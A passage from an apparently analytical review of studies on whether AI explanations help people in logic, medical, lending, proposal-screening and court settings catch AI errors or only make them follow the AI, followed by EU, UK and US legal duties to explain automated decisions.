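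On verbal logic, the AI's explanations raised people's scores by 24 points. About two thirds of the gain came from people accepting more of the AI's right answers, and a third came from correcting more of its wrong ones (recovery). The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the improvement in recovery would be statistically significant on its own.

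The first version also called trust and perceived clarity poor predictors of performance, but its ratings don't clearly support this. On the puzzles, students did best with probabilities, which they also rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust. On verbal logic, they did best with the AI's explanations and rated those highest. Three displays per task are too few to establish a rule.

### Predictions about strangers

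In the much larger experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 320 people predicted facts about strangers, such as whether a student would pass a course. No style of explanation made them meaningfully more accurate. With 80 people for each kind of display, a gain as large as the one on verbal logic would probably have shown up.

In a study by Marusich and colleagues, only neutral explanations led people to follow the AI more than they did when shown the prediction alone, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as the explanations became more persuasive. Exaggerated language in the extremely persuasive explanations may have put people off. Those explanations also slowed people down, even though the researchers started timing only once the whole explanation was on the screen.

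A further analysis compared how often people followed right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the predictions followed the right ones more often, so they had some sense of when to doubt the AI. Adding explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but its result is consistent with the finding that explanations did not improve accuracy.

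Participants found out after every decision whether they had been right. This feedback may have helped people with the book reviews in Bansal's study, but it had no obvious benefit here, perhaps because nothing in a student's profile shows that the AI has that case wrong.

### Two studies of law-school logic

Cohen's verbal logic result is hard to reconcile with that of Fernandes and colleagues, who used the same type of problem and found that reasoning summaries made no difference to scores. Their study had almost ten times as many people per group as Cohen's. Chance may have exaggerated Cohen's 24-point gain, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

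Explanations had much more room to improve people's scores in Cohen's study than in Fernandes's, even if they only persuaded people to follow the AI. Cohen's answer-only group solved 48.5% of the problems with an AI that was right 60% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. Fernandes's answer-only group solved 62% with an AI that was right half the time, and they could ask GPT-5 to explain itself.

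Cohen's participants were science and engineering students, most of whom seem to have studied in Israel, and the researchers did not test their English. A plain restatement of a dense English passage may have helped some of them more than it would help Fernandes's American participants.

The explanations also differed in content. For Cohen's verbal logic task, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write one or two sentences on how each of the four options related to the argument in the question, instead of summarising a model's reasoning. A reader who doubted the AI's choice could compare it with the other three. For the picture puzzles, the researchers asked Claude for only three or four lines on the option it selected as best.

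Comparing all the options probably helps especially with error recovery, because an explanation that argues for only one option is little use to someone who has rejected it. The loan applicant would have a similar problem if her assistant only gave reasons for writing to the credit bureau first. If it also said what would happen if she wrote to the bank first, she could compare the two.

### When the reader can check the text

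Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when readers can check them against the problem, which would make the three teams' results easier to reconcile. In the verbal logic task, everything readers needed to check an explanation was written on the same screen. If the explanation was that an option was irrelevant to the argument, readers could check this by reading the argument.

The picture puzzles also showed all the information on the screen, but readers had to turn a sentence about rows and shapes back into a picture before they could check it. Vasconcelos's maze participants had the same trouble with written directions. Claude's explanations of the puzzles may also have been poor. In the first experiment, Claude had difficulty counting the shapes in some grids, so the researchers gave it the counts.

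When the predictions were about strangers, people could confirm the facts in an explanation, such as that a student had missed two classes, but not that those facts meant the student would pass. In Palod's study, readers could see the working, but most didn't know enough physics or maths to check it.

People notice bad reasoning when the facts are easy. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, asked 68 people simple questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI's answers came with either sound reasoning or reasoning with a deliberate mistake. For Miami, the flawed reasoning placed the city in California but still reached the right answer. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning.

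That is a small drop for such obvious mistakes. In the Miami case, though, accepting the answer was right, because only the reasoning was wrong.

Making an explanation clearer does not seem to be enough to help people catch the AI's mistakes. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people saw reasoning about maths word problems in either the usual form or a clearer structure. They found the clearer version more useful and easier to use, but it made no significant difference to how accurately they judged the answers or how likely they were to correct them.

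Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with AI readers. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without the explanation. They then scored explanations by averaging the reader's accuracy across the four groups, so a reader who accepts every answer gets only 50%. Neither rewording the explanations nor adding phrases that expressed the right amount of confidence improved the score.

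Two methods did improve it, and both added new information. For maths, a model compared the explanation with its other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they differed. For factual questions, the model rewrote the explanation using the results of an outside fact-check. This supports the idea that readers need something to check explanations against, though Zhu and colleagues did not test the improved explanations on people.

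In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who checked facts with an AI's help gave more weight to the underlying evidence from outside the model than to the explanations. Irons and colleagues found signs that people relied too much on a language model's explanations, especially when the answers they had to check were long. Long answers take more work to compare with a source, so people are more tempted to accept a ready-made verdict.

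Palod's result with traces is the hardest for this account to explain. People who said they could not solve a problem still judged answers better with a trace than without one, although they presumably could not check the steps. They may have checked parts of the trace, such as the arithmetic, or relied on how confident and orderly it seemed. If they relied on appearance, they could judge R1's answers well but do badly with a model whose traces look as orderly when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

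Cohen and colleagues caution that their two tasks differed in the model, the explanations and the probabilities as well as the subject matter, so their experiments can't show which of these caused the difference in results. A better test would use one model and one set of verbal logic problems, with explanations of equal length that either argue for the AI's choice or compare all four options. If readers need something to check the AI's answer against, both kinds of explanation should help them accept right answers, but the comparisons should help them recover from more of its errors.

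## Studies with clinicians and patients

People with medical training can use what they know to check an AI's explanation, but most participants in the exam and logic studies lacked the knowledge to do this. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 257 students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese medical school. In each of 15 cases, the students divided 100% among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the 100% again. Half of the students also saw a paragraph explaining the recommendation. The AI was right in 73% of cases, while the students had scored about 62% on similar questions without it.

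Accuracy in this study means the probability that students ended up giving to the right drug.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |

Explanations added 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the students gained 3.3 points overall. Another draft of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points instead, but the figures in the table fit better with the overall gain of just over 3 points in both drafts.

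The harm from explanations fell mainly on students who had initially chosen the right drug. When the AI wrongly contradicted them, they stayed with the right drug in 35.7% of cases without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Explanations helped students who had started out wrong by about as much when the AI was right, raising the share of cases in which they switched to the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%.

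Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate each student thought the AI was. For example, someone who gives a drug 30% before the AI recommends it and 85% afterwards is treating the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85%, which doesn't follow from its formula.) By this measure, students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong.

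The 88.2% figure is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy, the gap highlighted in the abstract, but explanations account for only 4.3 of those points. Students without explanations already treated the AI as 83.9% accurate when it was right. Some of the 4.3-point increase may be reasonable, because a student who learns from the explanation that a patient's blood fats are far above the recommended level has a better reason to accept the drug than the AI's track record alone.

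Some students saw the AI's top two drugs with a percentage for each, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points in this format, compared with 3.1 for a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make the problem worse. However, students who saw an explanation in these cases still gave the right drug more often with percentages (11.6% of the time) than with a single recommendation (7.3%), so the percentages helped even though the explanations undid part of the benefit.

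### Explaining only when the AI is confident

Khanna and colleagues propose showing an explanation only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. They calculate that this would raise accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining every answer. They did not test the proposal on anyone, and their own figures support the opposite conclusion.

The threshold hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. It covers 52% of cases, and the AI was right in 74.4% of these and, by inference, in about 72% of the rest.

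The 4.4-point gain is also an average over only the 52% of cases where students would get an explanation. They would gain nothing in the other 48%, so the average over all cases is 0.52 × 4.4, or about 2.3 points, which is less than the 3.3 points from explaining everything. The paper's other proposal, to explain only to less able doctors, has the same problem, because its gain of 4.7 points applies to only half of the doctors. The dollar values look wrong too. Avoiding errors in 3.3% of 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 each, would save about $182 billion a year, but the paper gives $1.82 billion.

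A threshold could still be a good idea with a better measure of confidence. If being misled by a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as missing out on help with a right one, the results suggest explaining when

chance that the AI is right × 6.3 > chance that it is wrong × 4.9 × *k*

An explanation is worth showing if the AI is more than 44% likely to be right when *k* = 1, or more than 70% likely when *k* = 3. So for an AI like this one, the threshold would matter mostly for answers that are more likely wrong than right, or for decisions where a mistake does serious harm. This assumes that explanations have the same effect at every level of confidence, which may not be true.

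Doctors would also notice when an explanation was missing, and might take that as a warning. The closest test is *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), in which researchers hid some of an AI's predictions from clinicians. This reduced the harm to diagnosis and treatment from inaccurate predictions, but it also changed how clinicians balanced false alarms against missed conditions. Hiding only the explanation could have a different effect.

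### Marks on medical images

Before language models, explanations for doctors were often marks on an image, such as a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI. Regulators hoped these would help doctors notice when the AI was relying on the wrong thing. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this by giving clinicians advice from a deliberately biased model. The advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says part of the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means.

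Heatmaps may have no effect on physicians' accuracy. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), when the AI was right, physicians diagnosed 64% of cases correctly with its answer alone and 65% when they also saw a heatmap. When the AI was wrong, they diagnosed 27% correctly with the answer alone and 25% with the heatmap. The margins of error were at least 12 points in each direction, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

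Whether the explanation is correct seems to matter too. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a chest X-ray study with 85 doctors and medical students. Their certainty about a finding did not depend on the type of explanation, but it was highest when both the AI's advice and its explanation were correct.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026. In it, 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced readers each looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with its predictions, or with predictions and marks on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time.

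Correct AI advice with marks on the scan multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. Because the comparison is with no AI, this result doesn't show how much the marks added. It also leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong. Readers rated marked scans as more useful than plain predictions. They were about 1.8 seconds faster per scan with correct marked advice than without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yesil suggests that checking the marks took up the time they might have saved.

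The trial also found that readers lost more accuracy by ignoring right advice than by following wrong advice. This may be partly because right advice was four times as common. For example, if the advice was right on 40 scans and wrong on 10, a reader who ignored 15% of the right advice and followed half of the wrong advice would make six mistakes from ignoring right advice and five from following wrong advice, despite being much worse at dealing with wrong advice.

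### Written reasoning for radiologists

The medical experiment that comes closest to varying length is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

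| | Standard answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| AI's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges appear because Spitzer and colleagues separated correct from incorrect explanations. The two longer formats were about the same length, but radiologists did best with one and worst with the other, so word count can't explain the difference. Radiologists rated all three formats as similarly helpful.

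Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. The last row of the table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the standard answer followed wrong diagnoses just as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning's advantage over the standard answer seems to come from radiologists following right diagnoses more often and having more of them to follow. GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step, which alone could raise a group's score by up to five points.

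The researchers tried to correct for this with a statistical model that accounted for whether the AI was right, and step-by-step explanations still did better. They also separately analysed the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, apparently eight of the 20. Radiologists scored 94% on these with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the standard answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. These were easier cases, which radiologists without AI got right 78% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The format may matter, but 12.2 points is probably too high an estimate of the explanation's own effect.

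The poor result for the list is surprising because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. In the verbal logic experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations that compared all four options worked well, but the right answer was always among them.

### Sources and errors that doctors miss

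Citations should help doctors more than reasoning alone, because doctors can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The physicians also judged whether each source supported the answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice that contradicted their own answer 77% of the time, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time. When they thought none did, the figures were 34% and 92%. The citations may not have caused these differences, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say that a source supported it. Still, the results suggest that having a source to check is not enough if the reader misjudges it.

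Doctors can also miss mistakes in explanations of diagnoses they agree with. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), three doctors checked a language model's explanations of several hundred such diagnoses. At least two of them flagged an error in 4% to 5% of the explanations, and at least one did in 27% to 30%. When only one doctor flagged an error, it was often a real problem that the other two had missed.

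Less experienced readers may be more vulnerable to misleading explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly help. Khanna's students benefited from explanations of right answers, perhaps because they were further into their training, or because Khanna had more than twice as many participants and could detect smaller effects.

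Doctors may also have little time to read in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used simulated emergencies to compare no AI, an AI summary of the patient's information, and a summary with recommendations. The summary alone was not significantly better than no AI. People with only the summary were right 55% of the time when they answered while the case was still unfolding, and 65% when they answered in the decision period afterwards. Without AI, the figures were 56% and 55%. Participants chose when to answer, so this is only weak evidence that people needed time to benefit from the summary.

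### What doctors and patients prefer

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study of physicians and people standing in for patients (proxies). Both groups valued explanations of what caused a condition and how it works. The proxies were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the AI to reach another diagnosis. This could help a designer who wants patients to keep reading, but satisfaction does not show that patients understood the diagnosis or made better decisions.

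In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants wanted explanations to vary with the complexity of the case, and suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail. They also wanted to know how uncertain the prediction was and how reliable the explanation was. When they wrote explanations themselves, they often ruled out other diagnoses.

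The performance results support some of these wishes more than others. Khanna's less able students gained more from explanations than the more able ones, which supports giving them more detail. But Teng's novices did not improve significantly with correct explanations and became less accurate with misleading ones, so extra detail could also do them more harm. Spitzer's radiologists did not do well with a list of alternatives, although the list did not explain why the AI had ruled anything out.

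### Lay people with an explained diagnosis

Patients know less about medicine than any of these groups. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, by Xu at Columbia University, describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations improved lay people's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation.

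If those figures are percentage points, lay people benefit on average from the explanation when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Current systems may well exceed that accuracy on common conditions. But a patient with an unusual condition, where the AI is often wrong, could be worse off with the explanation.

MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* appears to describe the same research, in which non-experts and primary care providers diagnosed skin diseases. The non-experts became more accurate mostly by deferring to the AI. They trusted its written explanations, right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. A vague explanation contains little that a reader could recognise as false, so simplifying explanations by removing specific facts could make wrong answers more convincing. The primary care providers did best when they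 saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation.

### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

Most advice about trusting AI assumes that a doctor can correct many of its mistakes, which becomes harder to assume as AI improves. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). Generalist doctors, working alone with reference materials, got 36% right. On more typical emergency cases, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports scores of 80% for the system and 47% for the doctors.

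Suppose a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis on the difficult cases, and uses their own whenever they reject it. By Fok and Weld's formula, even a doctor who always knew when the AI was wrong would only get from 83% to about 89%. A doctor who rejects right answers can easily lose more than that. Overruling the AI does more good than harm only when

share of wrong answers rejected ÷ share of right answers rejected > odds that the AI is right ÷ odds that the doctor is right

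The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

| Cases | AI right | Person right alone | How many times likelier the person must be to reject a wrong answer than a right one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khanna's drug questions | 73% | 62% | 1.7 |
| Microsoft's emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 4.5 |
| Microsoft's difficult cases | 83% | 36% | 8.7 |

In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw full traces rejected 46% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, a ratio of about 1.8. That ratio would be just enough in the first row of the table and far too low in the others. The required ratios are probably higher in practice, because the table assumes that the AI's mistakes are no harder for the person than other cases.

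Trials of doctors using AI are consistent with this. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. In a third, doctors did better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but again they were not clearly better than the AI alone. In Spitzer's experiment, the AI alone beat every group of radiologists.

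Calibrated trust in such an AI means accepting almost all its answers on the kinds of case where it has proved accurate. An explanation that increased doctors' doubt about all those answers equally would do harm, even though doctors would catch more mistakes. Overreliance still matters, but underreliance can leave more patients without a correct diagnosis.

Microsoft's scores don't justify that much trust in an ordinary clinic yet. The comparison did not include the specialists or teams who, as Сизов points out, usually handle cases this difficult. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not measure patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

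A doctor may also have information the AI lacks, such as a symptom the patient mentioned only in person. The 83% then no longer applies, because the AI had the relevant facts when it scored that. A short list of the facts behind a diagnosis would probably be more useful here than a long argument for it, because the doctor could see at once what was missing.

This is even more true for patients. If someone could name the right diagnosis 10% of the time and the AI was right 83% of the time, overruling the AI would make sense only if that person were about 44 times more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one. But a patient can read the AI's list of their medicines, notice that one is missing, and tell the doctor.

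## Studies and legal duties in lending, courts and proposal screening

In lending, courts and funding competitions, as in medicine, one person uses an AI's answer to make a decision and another is affected by that decision. A loan officer needs to know when to overrule the AI. The applicant needs to know whether a refusal is based on a mistake, how to contest it, and what to change before applying again. An explanation that helps one of them may be no use to the other.

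Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment on allocating loans in which decision-makers were less eager to see explanations when fairness conflicted with their own pay.

### Screening proposals with an AI's advice

MIT Solve funds start-ups that work on social problems. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 proposals from its 2024 health equity competition and decided which should go on to outside judges. They made some of their 3,002 decisions without AI, some with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each person worked in two of the three conditions.

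GPT-4 judged the proposals on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the start-up had at least a prototype. The other two were matters of opinion: whether the application was complete and understandable, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with GPT-4 overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
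| Passed the proposal when GPT-4 would pass it | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Rejected it when GPT-4 objected on the facts | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Rejected it when GPT-4's objection was a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale made a clear difference only in the last row. Screeners could look up whether a prototype existed but not whether a proposal deserved a reviewer's time, so a confidently written rationale may have influenced them more on that question. There were also more screeners to persuade, because few initially agreed with GPT-4.

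Expertise did little to reduce the influence of the AI's advice. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) calls all 228 evaluators experienced, but 156 were students or recent graduates. The other 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. The AI's advice shifted both groups' decisions by about the same amount.

Screeners had a countdown of two and a half minutes for each proposal. GPT-4's rationales ran to about 200 words per criterion, so reading all five would take most people around four minutes, not counting the proposal itself. Yet screeners with rationales took no longer than the others. They must have skipped a lot of text, probably including parts of the proposals.

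To test whether the advice led to better choices, Lane and colleagues had MIT Solve judges rate the proposals for innovativeness, feasibility, impact and fit with the challenge. If screening is good, passed proposals should be rated well above rejected ones. Averaged over the four ratings, the gap was 0.19 points without AI, 0.36 with a bare recommendation and 0.33 with a rationale. Both kinds of advice seem to have helped, and the difference between them is too small to mean much.

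The researchers' conclusions differ between versions of the paper. In the version with these figures, they concluded that screeners with bare recommendations beat both other groups. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reported that both AI groups beat the group without AI, and that rationales added nothing to quality. In the newest version, which Wright quotes, bare recommendations improved decisions, as judged against an expert panel's verdicts, but rationales did not. In all three versions, rationales made people follow the AI more without making their decisions better than a bare recommendation did. It is less certain that rationales cancelled out the benefit of the recommendation.

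The newest account, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, attributes the harm to rejections. Screeners who saw a rationale rejected more proposals that the panel would have passed, though they also passed fewer that it would have rejected. Rejecting a good proposal is usually the worse mistake at this stage because it ends that proposal's chances, whereas the outside judges can still reject a weak one. But some extra strictness may have been welcome, since MIT Solve's staff normally pass about half of proposals. Screeners without AI passed 68%, and those with rationales passed 57%.

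As in the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, written reasons seem to have replaced some of people's own judgement. The tool that MIT Solve deployed leaves the hardest judgements to people. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, the tool gives each application a probability of passing, sorts the clear cases into "Pass" and "Fail", and sends the rest to a member of staff.

### Spotting errors in a credit decision

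The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, ran the largest experiment on people affected by decisions. In *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), 8,860 UK adults imagined applying for credit five times. Each time they saw an applicant's details, an algorithm's decision and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct judgements.

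One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three refusals were mistakes. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, the algorithm relied on one fact and ignored everything else, including an income of £180,000. In the last, it did not consider relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues compared four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants, without showing how the algorithm used it. The second listed only the factors the algorithm considered, and showed how much each mattered and in which direction. The third added sources and averages to the second, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule.

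| | All data | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | The same, plus the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged correctly overall | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Caught the wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Caught the reliance on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Caught the failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Knew which factor mattered most | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
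| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident and better at naming its most important factor, but they made worse decisions. The explanations that led to worse decisions would have scored higher on a survey of understanding and confidence.

People did best overall with the list of all the data, which contained the most data points, so the results don't show that shorter explanations are better. There was no group without an explanation, which makes it unclear how much any of the four helped.

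The last two columns give the fairest comparison, since those explanations differ only in whether they include the rule. Adding the rule cut the share of people who noticed the reliance on one fact by 12 percentage points. Belton and colleagues suggest that people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule was sensible. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, criticise explanations that only describe how a system works. An applicant can use a description to confirm that a bank applied its rule, but to dispute the rule, they need to know why the bank thinks it is a good one.

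Part of the difference may simply be that facts the algorithm had ignored were easier to notice in the list of all the data. The list could put an applicant's very high income next to the average for past applicants. The other explanations left these facts out, so people had to notice them in the applicant's details.

Which explanation is best also depends on which mistakes are most common. Compared with the list of all the data, the list of factors raised the share of people who caught the wrong data by 2 percentage points, but lowered the shares who caught the two mistakes in the algorithm's logic by 6 and 11 points. The list of factors would help people catch more mistakes overall only if wrong data were more than about four times as common as faulty logic. The loan applicant's problem, a late payment that the bank treated as missed, is closest to the wrong-data case, and more than nine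 in ten people caught the wrong data with any of the explanations.

The faulty-logic cases are also debatable. Belton and colleagues built their own simple model to predict who would miss a payment, and counted a refusal as a mistake if it contradicted the model's prediction. A cautious lender could reasonably refuse someone who earns £180,000 a year but has a recent debt collection account, so a participant who accepted that refusal was not obviously wrong.

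### Accepting an unfavourable ruling

Courts have begun to use AI too. Trinity College Dublin's examples include sentencing decisions in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia, and a German court that uses AI to prepare template text for judgments on air passengers' claims.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, one learned how the AI worked, and one learned how it had reached its recommendation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, people rated their confidence that the process was reliable at 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33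 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

The release presents lower intention to appeal as a benefit, but that depends on whether the ruling was right. The explanation may have spared someone a hopeless and expensive appeal, or it may have discouraged them from using the one procedure that could have corrected a wrong ruling. The release reports no comparison between right and wrong rulings, and no test of whether people understood the explanations.

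The explanations seem to have led people to acquiesce more than to understand. A general explanation of how an AI works tells someone little about whether it was right in their case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself (0.93 points). The researchers also found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and people can feel respected by an explanation without being able to judge it.

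On a more charitable reading, some people may have wanted to appeal because they suspected that the AI was arbitrary, and a description of how it worked could have given them a good reason to drop that suspicion. People also care about fair treatment apart from the outcome, so a court has reason to explain itself even to someone who will lose anyway. Even with the explanations, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale.

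A better test would give people some sound rulings and some with a legal mistake they could find, then count the appeals against each kind. A good explanation should reduce appeals against sound rulings and increase them against faulty ones.

### What citizens' juries wanted

In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, held two citizens' juries on when an AI should have to explain its decisions. The 36 jurors heard from experts over several days and discussed the question, which gave them more preparation than survey respondents usually get. They had to weigh accuracy against explanation in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, recruiting staff, and dealing with criminal offenders.

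In the two medical situations, participants generally put accuracy first, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. This makes sense because a rejected job applicant can use feedback or challenge a bias, while a stroke patient mainly needs a correct diagnosis.

The juries are good evidence of what people want after thinking about it, but the jurors did not have to use an explanation to find a mistake. The choice they faced also applies less well to language models, because hiding a model's reasoning trace does not make the model more accurate.

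### Legal duties to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people information in a concise, intelligible form and in plain language. People subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data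 would have changed the result.

By that standard, a company that gave a rejected borrower a full reasoning trace would probably not have met its duty. A concise post-hoc explanation could also fail, because the borrower is entitled to know what the company actually did with her data. The explanation has to be faithful as well as readable. If the company objects that the details are trade secrets, a regulator or court must see them and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the borrower's right to an explanation.

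Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in credit scoring and courts. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule it. The article does not specifically require a written rationale, and Lane's results suggest that adding one could make overreliance worse. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in it and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that a person makes based on the AI's output.

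The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and courts. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps the 2026 date, but it covers only high-risk systems. The package also postpones the rules that define these systems, so borrowers may not be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027 either.

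Britain has no specific rule on explaining AI credit decisions, as Belton and colleagues note. But the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to give customers the information they need for effective and properly informed decisions, and to test their communications where appropriate. A firm could meet the testing requirement with an experiment like the FCA's own. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, according to PYMNTS.

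American law is more specific about credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, a lender that refuses someone must give the specific, principal reasons on request, and many lenders put them in the refusal letter. Telling people their score was too low isn't enough. PYMNTS reports that Rohit Chopra, as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said the right to these reasons is "not diminished" when a company uses an algorithm it does not understand. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on later directors sharing Chopra's view.

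The official commentary on the regulation states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, though it sets no fixed number. It also lets lenders name a factor without explaining how it counted against someone. A letter could cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short.

### One refusal in three forms

Suppose the loan applicant's bank uses this formula and lends to anyone who scores at least 600:

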